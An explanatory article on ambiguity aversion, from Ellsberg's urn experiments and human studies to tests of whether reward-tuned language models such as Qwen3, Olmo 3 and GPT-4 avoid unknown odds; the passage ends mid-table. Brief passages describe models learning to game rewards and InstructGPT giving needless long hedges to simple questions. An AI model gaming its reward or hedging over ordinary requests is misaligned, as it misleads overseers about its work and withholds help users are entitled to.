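# Ambiguity aversion in reward-tuned language models and what it means for safety

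## What is the difference between risk and ambiguity, and what is reward tuning?

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown odds. Economists first described it in people choosing between bets, and researchers now look for it in language models too. Many of the models they test have gone through reward tuning, which is further training that pushes a model towards outputs that score well with human raters, with a second model that predicts those raters' judgements, or with an automatic checker. Saying that a tuned model "plays it safe" could mean that it avoids unknown odds, gives stock answers, or often refuses requests, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

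Discussions of ambiguity usually start with a thought experiment from the economist Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix, with anywhere from 0 to 100 of them red. The player draws a ball at random from one urn and wins $100 if it is the right colour, and nothing otherwise. When Ellsberg informally asked people which urn they would rather draw from, most preferred the urn with the known mix both for a bet on red and for a bet on black.

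No single estimate of what is in the unknown urn can produce both answers. Suppose the player does have some probability *p* in mind for drawing red from it, and write u(100) and u(0) for how much the player values winning and losing. A bet on red is then worth *p*·u(100) + (1 − *p*)·u(0) with the unknown urn, and ½·u(100) + ½·u(0) with the known one. As Sozzo (2019), in *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space*, works out, a strict preference for the known urn means that

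(*p* − ½) × (u(100) − u(0)) < 0.

Because winning is better than losing, preferring the known urn means that *p* is below ½. In the bet on black, the unknown urn wins with probability 1 − *p*, so preferring the known urn again means that 1 − *p* is below ½ and *p* is above ½. No value of *p* is consistent with both preferences.

The contradiction requires both choices. A player who picks the known urn for red, and is never asked about black, may simply suspect that the other urn is mostly black. The argument depends only on the player preferring winning to losing, not on how much. Both urns offer the same two payoffs, so even a strong dislike of gambling can't explain the choices. Ellsberg also did not let the player choose the colour. A player who could choose could remove the ambiguity by tossing a fair coin to decide between red and black, because the unknown urn would then have exactly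 a half chance of winning whatever it contained.

### Risk, ambiguity and the two aversions

Risk is uncertainty in which the probabilities of the outcomes are known, and ambiguity is uncertainty in which they are unknown. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to the economist Frank Knight's 1921 work. The paper uses "uncertainty" to mean ambiguity, as many economists do. The urns are a problem for Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, in which a rational person acts as if a single set of probabilities governed the world and so treats ambiguity as risk when making a choice.

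Knight would probably have been surprised by the urn results. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, argue that his distinction concerned whether objective probabilities exist, either from calculation or from past frequencies, and that he expected people without them to form an estimate and treat it like any other probability. Ellsberg later discovered that Knight had considered nearly the same urns and concluded that the uninformed player would have to treat the colours as equally likely.

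Ellsberg described ambiguity as a quality that depends on the amount, type, reliability and consistency of a person's information. Ambiguity can therefore be high when information is plentiful but conflicting. In Sozzo's medical example, one doctor gives a patient a definite probability of having a serious disease, and then other doctors give estimates far above and far below it, which leaves the patient less sure of the odds than before. Ambiguity also comes in degrees. Ellsberg found that people who had seen a small, evenly split sample from the unknown urn became somewhat less reluctant to draw from it, though they would still pay less for it than for the known urn.

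Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff. Someone who takes $45 in cash over a coin toss for $100 is risk averse, since the toss is worth $50 on average. Ambiguity aversion means preferring known odds to unknown odds when nothing suggests that the unknown odds are worse. Either can occur without the other: the person who took the $45 may not care which urn the ball comes from, and a keen gambler who would take the coin toss may still avoid the unknown urn. (Machina and Siniscalchi call people ambiguity neutral if they are indifferent between the urns and ambiguity loving if they prefer the unknown one.)

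Preferring known odds counts as ambiguity aversion only when nothing suggests the unknown odds are worse, and this condition is important outside the laboratory. A doctor who prefers an established drug because most untested drugs fail has a belief about the odds, which Savage's theory can handle. An ambiguity-averse doctor would prefer the established drug even without that belief. Ellsberg describes such people as acting "as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely" than in their own best estimates, although they do not expect the worst.

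### Unknown odds and unclear requests

Outside economics, "ambiguous" usually describes wording, which causes confusion in discussions of language models. If a user tells a model to delete the old backups, it may be unclear which backups count as old. If a user asks how to open a locked door without a key, the request is clearly worded but the user's purpose is unclear. The urn bet is ambiguous in a different sense, because the offer and the player's goal are both clear but the odds are unknown.

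An unclear request can have known odds. A company with good logs might know that 70% of the people who type a certain sentence mean one thing by it and 30% mean another. The request is still unclear, but the uncertainty about its meaning is now ordinary risk. An unclear request also differs from the urn in practice, because the user generally knows what they meant and asking them can settle it, while nobody present can tell the player what the urn contains.

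### From text prediction to reward tuning

A chat model starts as a base model, which its developers train only to predict text. The base model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) in a very large body of writing, and training raises the probability of the one that actually came next. The model scores best when its probabilities match how often each continuation appears, so if writers continue a sentence in two ways equally often, it should give each a probability of one half. This training does not reward the model for answering a user. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 with George W. Bush, then continuing with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling rules and the calendar. Rafailov, Sharma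 and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give another reason to train the model further, which is that it should know about a misconception that half of people believe but should not repeat it in half of its answers.

Instruction tuning comes next. The model still learns by next-token prediction (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026), but the text now consists of prompts paired with good responses, so the model does well by imitating whoever wrote the responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, with contractors writing demonstrations. Recent training uses far more data. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, used about nine million examples from public datasets, several of which contain responses that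 other models wrote.

After that, the developers score what the model writes instead of showing it what to write. This is called reward tuning, and it takes three main forms.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to the same prompt. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a number. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

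exp(*r*A) / (exp(*r*A) + exp(*r*B)),

where *r*A and *r*B are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even split between raters, and a one-point lead means that about 73% prefer A. The language model then practises on new prompts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model, which is usually the instruction-tuned model it started from. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and also preserves some variety. What earns reward here is predicted approval, from particular people: Ouyang and colleagues are frank that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

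Direct preference optimisation (DPO), developed by Rafailov and colleagues, uses the same kind of comparisons but needs no separate reward model or practice rounds. Given a preferred and a rejected answer, it adjusts the language model directly, rewarding it for raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round have a larger effect on the adjustment.

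The remaining form of reward tuning uses a checker instead of opinion, and rewards the model only if the checker confirms that its output is correct. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and applied it to mathematics and to instructions that a program can check. An honest "I don't know" therefore receives no reward, the same as a wrong answer, unless the designers add a separate reward for it.

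Current models often go through several of these. Chang and colleagues begin with instruction tuning, continue with checkable rewards for reasoning and coding, then train instruction following and tool use, and end with RLHF. They leave the rewards that are easiest to game until last so that the model spends less time learning to game them. Having several stages complicates the study of ambiguity aversion, because a preference for known odds in the finished model could have arisen at any of them, including the text prediction that came before any reward. Researchers can locate its source only by comparing the same model at successive stages.

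### Five behaviours that pass for caution

People call a model cautious when it does any of the following, and the examples have little in common.

- Choosing known odds. The experiment in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offers models a draw from an urn of 25 red and 25 black balls or from an urn of 50 balls in an unspecified mix, with the same prize for red. Most of the models take the known urn nearly every time.
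- Giving the most typical answer. A user asks for the name of any fruit, and the model answers "apple" on every attempt. No odds are in play, and "quince" would have been no more dangerous.
- Hedging or abstaining. A hedge is an answer wrapped in qualifications, like the "long hedging answers to simple questions" that Ouyang and colleagues list among InstructGPT's faults. Abstention gives no answer, on the ground that the answer is unknown or unknowable, as when a model declines to guess how many red balls the unknown urn holds.
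- Refusing. A model that could explain how to pick a lock declines to, because of what the user might do with the explanation. Ignorance has nothing to do with it.
- Asking a question. A user wants a table booked for Friday, and the model asks for how many people.

Only the urn choice bears directly on ambiguity aversion, because its two options differ in whether the odds are known. The consequences of refusing a request can be as uncertain as those of answering it, even though refusal may look like the known option. The person asking about the lock may be a burglar, or may have a child on the other side of the door.

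### Three meanings of "low variance"

Writers also describe tuned models as "low variance", which can mean that a model produces similar text when sampled repeatedly on the same prompt, that its answers earn consistent reward scores, or that the real-world consequences of its answers fall within a narrow range.

Even similarity of text needs careful interpretation. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers per prompt from versions of the open model Olmo 3 at different stages of training. By their measure, the 16 answers included an average of about 3.4 distinct answers for the base model and about 1.8 for the finished models. Yet variety of wording held steady or rose, so the tuned models were expressing the same content in different words. Answers that were similar in phrasing and topic could also still disagree. On questions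 about contested values, one line of tuned models gave answers that contradicted each other, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

The similarity of a model's answers doesn't determine how steady their scores are. Two solutions to a sum can match except for the last digit, and a checker will pass one and fail the other, while two programs written quite differently can both pass every test. Standard reward tuning maximises the average reward and doesn't favour steady scores as such. Leaving aside the penalty for drift, a model whose answers score 0 half the time and 10 the other half does as well as one that always scores 5.

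Consequences are even further removed from the reward, because most of these methods score the text. Training on tool use comes closer, since the reward can depend on whether a program ran correctly or a task in a simulated environment was completed. For example, a model might tell everyone who asks to put their savings into the same company, in the same friendly sentence. Raters who like the sentence would score it the same each time, but the savings would depend on how the company does, and if it failed, every user who followed the advice would lose money at once.

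The urn example shows that preferring known odds is different from preferring a narrow spread of outcomes. Either urn pays $0 or $100. The known urn has exactly even odds, which give the payoff a standard deviation of $50, the largest possible for any mix of red and black balls. An ambiguity-averse player who insists on the known urn therefore chooses the mix with the widest spread of payoffs.

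## How do people respond to unknown odds?

Ellsberg put his question to people informally. Economists and psychologists have since run it as an experiment many times, usually for real money. *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2014) collected 40 of the results. In the median experiment, 58.5% of subjects were ambiguity averse, but the share ranged from 8% to 93%.

Some of these people may have thought the two urns were equally good but, having to pick one, chose the known urn just because they knew more about it. Experimenters can check for this by making the unknown urn slightly more valuable, since a subject who is only breaking a tie will then switch. Across the experiments that included this check, an average of 51.2% of subjects were averse to ambiguity.

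Oechssler and Roomets tested for ambiguity aversion with an urn of 30 marbles. In one version, 9 were green and the other 21 were yellow or blue in an unknown mix. Each subject bet once, on green or on one of the other two colours, and won €6 if that colour was drawn. A subject with no reason to expect more yellow than blue should expect 10 or 11 of each, which makes green a slightly worse bet. About 40% of subjects were ambiguity averse. Roughly a quarter made choices that favoured ambiguity, although their written explanations allow other interpretations of those choices.

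The preference also seems to be weak. In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) ran a larger experiment in which 501 subjects chose between two opaque bags of 100 coloured chips, one with a known mix and one with an unknown mix. Subjects picked their own winning colour before they knew what the experiment involved, so nobody could have filled the bag to make them lose. When the prize was €20 and the known bag gave an even chance of winning it, 61% took the known bag. Kocher and colleagues then varied the odds of the known bag to find where each subject would switch. The median subject treated the unknown bag as equal to a known 48% chance, only two percentage points below an even chance. Subjects' attitudes to ambiguity did not correlate significantly with their attitudes to risk.

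### Unlikely events and losses

The standard bet gives people a fairly good chance of winning. Kocher and colleagues also tried bets with a 10% chance, using bags with up to ten colours, and bets in which drawing the chosen colour cost the subject €20. Each subject saw only one kind of bet.

| Bet | Chose the unknown bag (all subjects) | Chose the unknown bag (leaving out near-neutral subjects) |
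|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 38.9% | 15.4% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 47.9% | 64.7% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 57.7% | 71.4% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63.0% | 28.0% |

Subjects as a whole clearly favoured the known bag only in the first row. In all four groups, most people (63% to 78%) had switching points consistent with indifference to ambiguity. The rest avoided ambiguity when they had a fair chance of winning or a small chance of losing, and sought it in the other two cases. Hope and fear would explain this. When the known bag has ten winning chips in a hundred, people may hope that the unknown bag has many more, and when the ten chips are losing ones, they may fear that it does. But the groups in the right-hand column are small, with 17 to 26 people each, and the result for unlikely losses changes direction depending on whether near-neutral subjects are included.

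An experimenter who uses only the standard bet is therefore testing people in the condition where they appear most averse to ambiguity. Many real decisions that economists explain by ambiguity aversion, such as buying insurance, involve unlikely losses instead.

### Expertise and comparison

Chip Heath and Amos Tversky (1991) studied how people bet when they have relevant knowledge, which nobody has about the contents of an urn. *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?* (Chen, 2024) describes their experiment. Participants first predicted real events and said how likely each prediction was to be right. They could then bet either on their own prediction or on a chance device with the same probability of winning. An ambiguity-averse person should always choose the device, because only the device has known odds. Instead, participants tended to bet on their own predictions when they felt they understood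 the topic, and on the device when they didn't.

This suggests that people dislike betting when they feel ignorant, and that unknown odds matter because they produce that feeling. Craig Fox and Tversky (1995) argued that the feeling depends on comparison. When the same people priced both of Ellsberg's bets, they priced the unknown urn lower. When separate groups each priced only one of the bets, the difference mostly disappeared. People don't seem to think much about the missing information unless they can compare the unknown urn with the known one.

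### Suspicion of a better-informed opponent

In most of these experiments, the experimenter fills the urn. Subjects may suspect that it is rigged to reduce payouts, or may notice that the experimenter knows more than they do. Avoiding bets against someone who knows more is sensible in ordinary life, for example when buying a used car from someone who has driven it for years. Subjects could be following a good rule where it doesn't apply.

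Chen tested this by having participants set the unknown odds for one another. Each of 418 people sent one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to everyone else in the session, which had no effect on the sender's own winnings. Each participant's winning symbol was the one that most of the others had sent. Participants could bet at no cost on either symbol or on either side of a fair coin, and a winning bet paid €4. In 14 of 16 sessions they preferred the symbols to the coin, which reverses the usual result. These participants had no financial reason to report their preferences carefully, but Chen found the same preference in further sessions where the choice of bet determined the payment.

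However, the experiment changed more than the presence of an informed opponent. Participants tended to bet on the symbol they had sent themselves, presumably because they expected others to think alike. Someone who believes that 60% of the room will choose the heart has a good reason to bet on the heart rather than on a coin toss. Chen acknowledges that these beliefs might have outweighed a small amount of ambiguity aversion.

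Oechssler and Roomets tested ambiguity aversion with an urn that no one could rig and whose contents subjects had no way to predict. Before explaining the experiment, they had subjects hammer nails into a board. The board became the back of a machine in which rubber balls bounced off the nails into white or black bags, and the number of balls in each colour of bag set the number of yellow and blue marbles in the urn. Not even the experimenters could have known the mix in advance. Ambiguity aversion was about as common as in a control test where someone could have manipulated the urn. Chen objects that subjects were told the machine was meant to make the contents unpredictable, which may have steered them away from it. Even so, suspicion seems to explain only part of ambiguity aversion.

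### Difficulty with compound chances

A compound chance is one built out of other chances. Suppose a computer picks a number from 0 to 100 with equal probability and puts that many red balls in an urn of 100. The chance of drawing red is 50%, but working that out takes a step that the plain 50–50 urn doesn't require. People may treat Ellsberg's unknown urn as a problem of this sort and value it less because it is hard. By Chen's account, Yoram Halevy found in 2007 that people who were indifferent to ambiguity could combine compound chances correctly, while those who were sensitive to it almost always failed. The connection may not be that strong in general, since Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, point out that it was much weaker in a 2015 experiment by Mohammed Abdellaoui and colleagues.

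Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, used a bet in which ambiguity can only help. The player draws a ball, puts it back, draws again from the same urn, and wins $3 if the two balls have the same colour. If a fraction *p* of the balls is red, the chance of winning is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = ½ + 2(*p* − ½)²,

which is never below one half. An urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls wins exactly half the time, a 60–40 urn wins 52% of the time, and an urn of a single colour always wins. Even a player who fears the worst has no reason to avoid the unknown urn, since the worst possible mix is an even one. Nearly all existing models of ambiguity aversion therefore rule out a preference for the known urn.

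Of the 708 Americans in the experiment, 44.6% preferred the known urn anyway. Jabarian and Lazarus inferred this by presenting each bet separately and finding the sum of money that a subject considered equal to it. On average, subjects valued the two-ball bet at $1.10 with the known urn and $1.01 with the unknown one. They valued a bet on a single draw from the known urn at $1.18, although both bets on that urn win half the time.

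Most subjects understood that a lopsided urn is better for this bet. They valued the bet at $2.08 when they learned that at least 95 of the 100 balls were red, but at only $0.99 when they learned that between 40 and 60 were. Of 179 subjects, 147 put three such urns in the right order. They were less accurate about the exact odds. Three balls drawn from the known urn match a quarter of the time, so a $3 prize for a match is worth 75 cents on average, but subjects valued it at 98 cents.

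Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people dislike ambiguity in itself, though they concede that complexity is hard to separate from it. Their results suggest that complexity plays a large role. Subjects paid less for two draws from the known urn than for one, although both bets have even odds and neither is ambiguous. Another version of the two-ball bet used an urn filled by a known random process, which removed the ambiguity but kept the complexity. Subjects discounted this bet nearly as much as the version with the unknown urn, and the difference was not statistically significant. People who disliked one of these bets also tended to dislike the others, with correlations of about 0.9 or higher. Some of that correlation arises because each measure is calculated from the value of the same single draw.

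Kuzmics and colleagues found a similar pattern while staying closer to Ellsberg's design. Their known urn held 49 white balls and 51 red, and the unknown urn held 100 green and yellow balls. Subjects were going to see two draws from the unknown urn, with the first ball put back before the second draw, and had to say in advance whether they would bet on white, green or yellow after each possible result. Of 27 subjects, 17 planned to bet on white if the two balls differed, which wins 49% of the time. Betting on whichever colour came up first would have been better. Green-then-yellow and yellow-then-green are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so this plan wins exactly half the time after a mixed result. When asked what they would have done without the preliminary draws, 15 of the 17 again said white, which suggests that they were thinking about the problem much as Ellsberg's subjects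 did. The sample is very small, but a pure taste for known odds would not lead anyone to a plan that does worse for every mix of green and yellow. (The exceptions are urns of a single colour, where a mixed result can't happen.)

### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

Defenders of ambiguity aversion say that people who lack reliable information can't form confident beliefs about the urn with unknown odds, and that preferring the urn with known odds is a reasonable response. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, disagree. They borrow a test of rationality from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who developed the most popular model of ambiguity-averse choice. A choice passes if the person doesn't regret it after hearing an analysis of the decision that contains no new information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think ambiguity-averse people would regret their choices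 once they saw what their preference implies for a series of decisions.

Their examples use an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown mix. Suppose a player wins $10 if the ball drawn is yellow, and must name either black or red as a second winning colour. Naming red gives her exactly 80 winning balls, while naming black gives her anywhere from 40 to 120, so she names red if she is ambiguity averse. Now someone offers to tell her, for free and before she chooses, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she has won. If it isn't, she is choosing between 40 black balls and an unknown number of red ones, and the same dislike of unknown odds leads her to name black. If she foresees that the news would make her abandon her preferred plan, she will refuse to hear it. Otherwise, she may pay a small fee for the chance to name red later, then name black,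 and end up with a bet she could have had without paying.

She could instead resolve to stick to her plan whatever she hears. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that she would then be swayed by money she has already spent. Suppose that yellow pays $10 only if she has paid a fee in advance. If the fee is $3, she pays it, and when she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she names red as planned. If the fee is $4, she doesn't pay it, and after learning the same thing, she names black. She has the same information and remaining options in both cases, and the only difference is that in the first she has paid a fee she can't recover.

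Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts most of the reasoning but sees nothing embarrassing in it. A theory of choice can't allow every attitude to ambiguity while also requiring people to keep to their plans and to consider only what can still happen. Siniscalchi regards which of the three to give up as a matter of taste. On this view, the player refuses to hear about the yellow ball because she knows that she couldn't hold herself to red afterward, and that matters more to her than the information, not because she dislikes information. If she could bind herself to a plan, free information would never hurt her, because she could always commit to ignoring it. Siniscalchi likens her to a smoker who flushes the cigarettes away. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected that comparison, arguing that a craving is a physical fact, while people can change how they think about urns.

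Gilboa and Schmeidler's test depends partly on what people do after an explanation, and the evidence on that is mixed. Chen cites a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Tversky in which 80% of subjects remained ambiguity averse after learning about the paradox. That supports the defenders, but the study concerns single choices, while Al-Najjar and Weinstein's case is about sequences. Jabarian and Lazarus report that explanatory videos reduced the paradoxical choices in an earlier version of the green-and-yellow experiment. The two-ball result is even harder to defend as rational. Siniscalchi's own minimum standard excludes options that are worse in every case, and the known urn is worse for every mix except an even one, where the two urns are equal.

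### What a sound test requires

A person or language model can pick the urn with known odds for many reasons besides ambiguity aversion, so a test for ambiguity aversion has to rule those out.

- Ask about both colours, to rule out a simple belief that the unknown urn is mostly black. But asking the same subject twice can hide real aversion. If the experimenter pays out one of the two bets at random, taking the unknown urn both times removes the ambiguity, just as tossing a coin to choose the colour would. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated their choices as a package in this way. Putting red to one random group and black to another avoids the problem. If 70% of each group choose the known urn, different beliefs about the mix can't explain it, because at most 100% of people can be divided between thinking red less likely and thinking black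 less likely.
- Make the known urn slightly worse, with 49 winning balls out of 100, so that indifference doesn't look like aversion.
- Balance the order of the options. In Chen's second experiment, showing a particular symbol first made people less likely to bet on the unknown urn.
- Leave no informed opponent, and no hint about which way the unknown odds lean. Chen's design achieves the first of these but not the second.
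- Include unlikely events and losses as well as even chances of a gain.
- Present the bets side by side to some subjects and singly to others. Showing them one at a time is not enough if each subject sees them all, as in the two-ball experiment, because subjects can still compare the bet in front of them with one they remember.
- Add a bet with known but compound odds. If a subject avoids it as strongly as the unknown urn, difficulty with the calculation may account for both.

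## Do reward-tuned models avoid unknown odds?

In the experiments described here, most tuned models chose the urn with known odds, often far more consistently than people do. But the experiments left out most of the checks needed in human research, and none of the urn tests included a base model. The studies that compare models before and after tuning mostly measure attitudes to risk, and their results don't carry over to ambiguity.

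### An urn test on open models

*Sparks of Rationality* tested models from three families with public weights: Qwen3 from Alibaba, Llama 3.1 from Meta and Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. Each trial offered the known and unknown urns in random order, and the researchers varied the size of the prize. Most models took the known urn on nearly every trial, whereas 61% of people chose it in Kocher and colleagues' version of the bet.

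Olmo 3 7B Instruct mostly chose by position, which made it look indifferent between the urns. Because the order was random, a model that always takes the first option picks the known urn half the time, as an indifferent model would. If the researchers had always listed the known urn first, the same habit would have looked like complete ambiguity aversion.

This caution did not extend to gambles with known odds. The researchers offered the smaller of their two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion parameters, a choice between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose average payoff was 5% to 15% higher or lower than that sum. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, it switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble at about the point where the gamble became better on average. It also valued money almost in proportion to the amount, treated probabilities nearly as stated, and gave losses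 about the same weight as gains. When models answered without reasoning, their choices were less orderly and often barely changed as the gamble improved.

This Qwen3 model was close to risk neutral when the odds were known, so risk aversion can't explain why it avoided the urn with unknown odds. Ambiguity aversion was similarly separate from risk aversion in Kocher and colleagues' human subjects.

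The researchers also tried to change the models' choices with sadness, which makes people less averse to ambiguity. Telling Qwen3 4B to act sad made it slightly more averse. Adding a pattern associated with sad text to the model's internal activations worked better, and the model chose the known urn less often as the researchers strengthened the pattern. Olmo 3 Think, a version of Olmo 3 trained to reason before answering, also moved towards neutrality.

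This result is hard to interpret because a model that has lost track of the task also drifts towards an even split, as Olmo 3 Instruct did. In the tests with known odds, strong doses of an emotional pattern made Qwen3 4B less responsive to average payoffs. Similar confusion could explain some of the apparent fall in ambiguity aversion, although the model's choices still varied with the size of the prize.

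### GPT-4 and the three-colour urn

Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2024), in *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, had earlier given GPT-4 another of Ellsberg's bets. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Given a choice between $100 for drawing red and $100 for drawing yellow, GPT-4 chose red. Given a choice between $100 for red or black and $100 for yellow or black, it chose yellow or black. In the human study the paper used for comparison, about 60% of people chose red in the first bet and 72% chose yellow or black in the second.

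In both cases GPT-4 took the side with known odds. The choices conflict because black wins on either side of the second bet, so it can't affect which side is better. Write *p*R and *p*Y for the player's probabilities of drawing red and yellow, and set the value of winning nothing at zero. The advantage of the side that includes red is then

(*p*R − *p*Y) × u(100)

in both bets. A player who strictly prefers red in the first should also prefer red or black in the second.

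GPT-4 explained its first choice by comparing the best and worst cases. Yellow might win two-thirds of the time, but it would never win if there were no yellow balls, so red was "the safer choice". This resembles the maxmin rule, which picks the option with the highest expected value under the least favourable odds. In explaining its second choice, GPT-4 wrongly concluded that a bet with exactly 60 winning balls had a higher chance of winning than one with between 30 and 90. Nobandegani and colleagues point out that the bet with 30 to 90 winning balls is better whenever fewer than 30 balls are yellow. Bad reasoning may therefore explain the choice as much as any dislike of ambiguity does.

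With known odds, GPT-4 was more consistent than people are. The Allais paradox starts with a choice between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 with a 33% chance, $2,400 with a 66% chance and nothing with a 1% chance. In one experiment, only 18% of people took the gamble. The second choice removes the 66% chance of $2,400 from both options, which leaves a 33% chance of $2,500 or a 34% chance of $2,400, and 83% of people chose the larger prize. Under expected utility theory, making the same change to both options shouldn't reverse anyone's preference. GPT-4 calculated the average payoffs and took the riskier option both times, even though the first gamble paid only $9 more on average than the certain $2,400.

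Nobandegani and colleagues then told GPT-4 the general principle behind the urn problem, that adding the same winning event to both options shouldn't change which one is preferred, and its choices became consistent. People seem less willing to change their choices, judging by the study in which 80% remained ambiguity averse after learning about the paradox. But GPT-4's developers had trained it to follow instructions, and the principle nearly gives away the answer, so we can't tell from its compliance whether the original choices were an error or a preference.

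### Ties and habits

In both experiments, a model with no preference between known and unknown odds could look ambiguity averse. Someone with no reason to expect more of one colour than another would expect a $30 bet to pay $15 on average with either urn in *Sparks of Rationality*. In the three-colour problem, the same person would give red and yellow a one-third chance each, so both choices are between equally good bets, and GPT-4's pair of choices is consistent with expected utility theory. Neither experiment made the known odds slightly worse to see whether the model would switch to the unknown ones.

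Ties cause more trouble with language models than with people. A model gives each possible reply a probability, and both experiments used settings that pick the most probable reply instead of drawing one at random. Under these settings, a model that puts 55% on the known urn and 45% on the unknown one will choose the known urn every time.

This makes it risky to compare percentages for people with those for models. When 61% of people choose the known urn, the figure is a share of individuals. A single model that chooses it on 99% of trials may have only a tiny preference that persisted when the wording, the prize and the order changed.

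Varying the known odds to find a switching point, as Kocher and colleagues did with people, would show how strong a model's preference is. Suppose that when *k* of the 100 balls in the known urn are winners, the model takes that urn with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *b*(*k* − 50)))).

Here *a* is how strongly the model favours the known urn when the chances are even, and *b* is how strongly it responds to each extra winning ball. The model is indifferent when *k* = 50 − *a*/*b*. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.2, it takes the known urn 60% of the time at even chances and switches at 48 winning balls, as the median human subject did. A model ten times as decisive, with *a* at 4 and *b* at 2, takes the known urn 98% of the time at even chances but still switches at 48. Tuning tends to narrow a model's outputs, so a tuned model could choose the known urn far more often than its base model without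 being any more averse to ambiguity.

The urn test in *Sparks of Rationality* lacked most other safeguards used with people. It paid only for red, and the prompt did not specify who had filled the urn. The models always saw the urns side by side, with a fair chance of a gain, and the test included no losses, unlikely events or compound odds.

### Textbook answers

A model may also choose the known urn because its training data describes the experiment. Ellsberg's urns appear in many textbooks, which typically report that most people prefer the known urn without saying how large the majority is. A model that repeated this would choose the known urn almost every time, even though the human majority is often modest. *Sparks of Rationality* raises a similar possibility for its results on the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer.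 Researchers have written about that game so often that models may have learned how people play it from those descriptions.

Other results count against this explanation. People usually ask more to sell something they own than they would pay to buy it. This is also a textbook finding, but every model tested in *Sparks of Rationality* did the reverse. Qwen3 4B, for example, asked an average of $5.17 to sell a set of ordinary objects and would pay $7.89 to buy them. GPT-4 also avoided the Allais paradox, which is about as famous as Ellsberg's. Models that were just reproducing the best-known human results should have shown both of these patterns too.

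However, textbooks also teach readers to compare average payoffs, and a model can apply that lesson whenever the odds are known. It can't calculate a definite average for the unknown urn, so it may rely instead on what its training text associates with such a choice. That could be a famous result or ordinary advice about avoiding the unknown.

The two-ball bet from Jabarian and Lazarus would be a useful check because it resembles the textbook case, but ambiguity can only improve the odds. A model that worked out the odds would have no reason to avoid the unknown urn. A model that kept choosing the known urn might be repeating a familiar answer or making the same mistake as the 44.6% of people who did so. A bet without urns or coloured balls would better distinguish these two explanations, for example a choice between two delivery firms, only one of which has a published record.

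Reading the model's reasoning won't necessarily help. In one example from *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3 8B had to say whether it preferred $20 or $30. It wrote at length about whether the question was a test, decided that "Indifferent" was probably the correct reply because it couldn't receive money, and then answered $30.

### Training a model to be harmless, helpful and honest

In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) compared models before and after extra tuning, but they tested only attitudes to risk, not to unknown odds. (This Ouyang is not the lead author of the InstructGPT paper.) They first measured the risk attitudes of 50 models using five tasks and found a wide range, from models that staked everything to models that staked nothing. Models ranked safer on an industry leaderboard were somewhat more risk averse, but the safety ranking accounted for only about 9% of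 the variation in two of the tasks.

The researchers then fine-tuned five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour. The largest changes were in Mistral 7B Instruct, which had the weakest safeguards at the start. When asked directly about its attitude to risk, the original model gave mixed answers, leaning slightly towards risk-loving. After training, every answer was "risk-averse". Its self-rated willingness to take risks fell from 6.28 to 4.05 out of 10, and the amount it invested from a $10 stake fell from $5.65 to $1.05. In a choice among six gambles, its average answer moved from about the fourth safest to the second safest, which lowers the average payoff by about $4.

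These effects are large, but they didn't come from reward tuning. Ouyang and colleagues started with an instruction-tuned model and used only supervised training on example answers. In the terms used here, they added a second round of instruction tuning. The study shows that a small set of examples about good behaviour can change how a model answers questions about money, but it can't show the effect of training with a reward.

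It also isn't clear that the trained model had become more risk averse, as opposed to less responsive. Ouyang and colleagues told different versions of Mistral to adopt a particular attitude and then asked how much of $10 they would invest:

| Version of Mistral | Told to be risk-loving | Told to be risk-neutral | Told to be risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $8.16 | $7.16 | $1.78 |
| Trained on harmlessness only | $9.00 | $4.39 | $0.10 |
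| Trained on all three | $0 | $0 | $0 |

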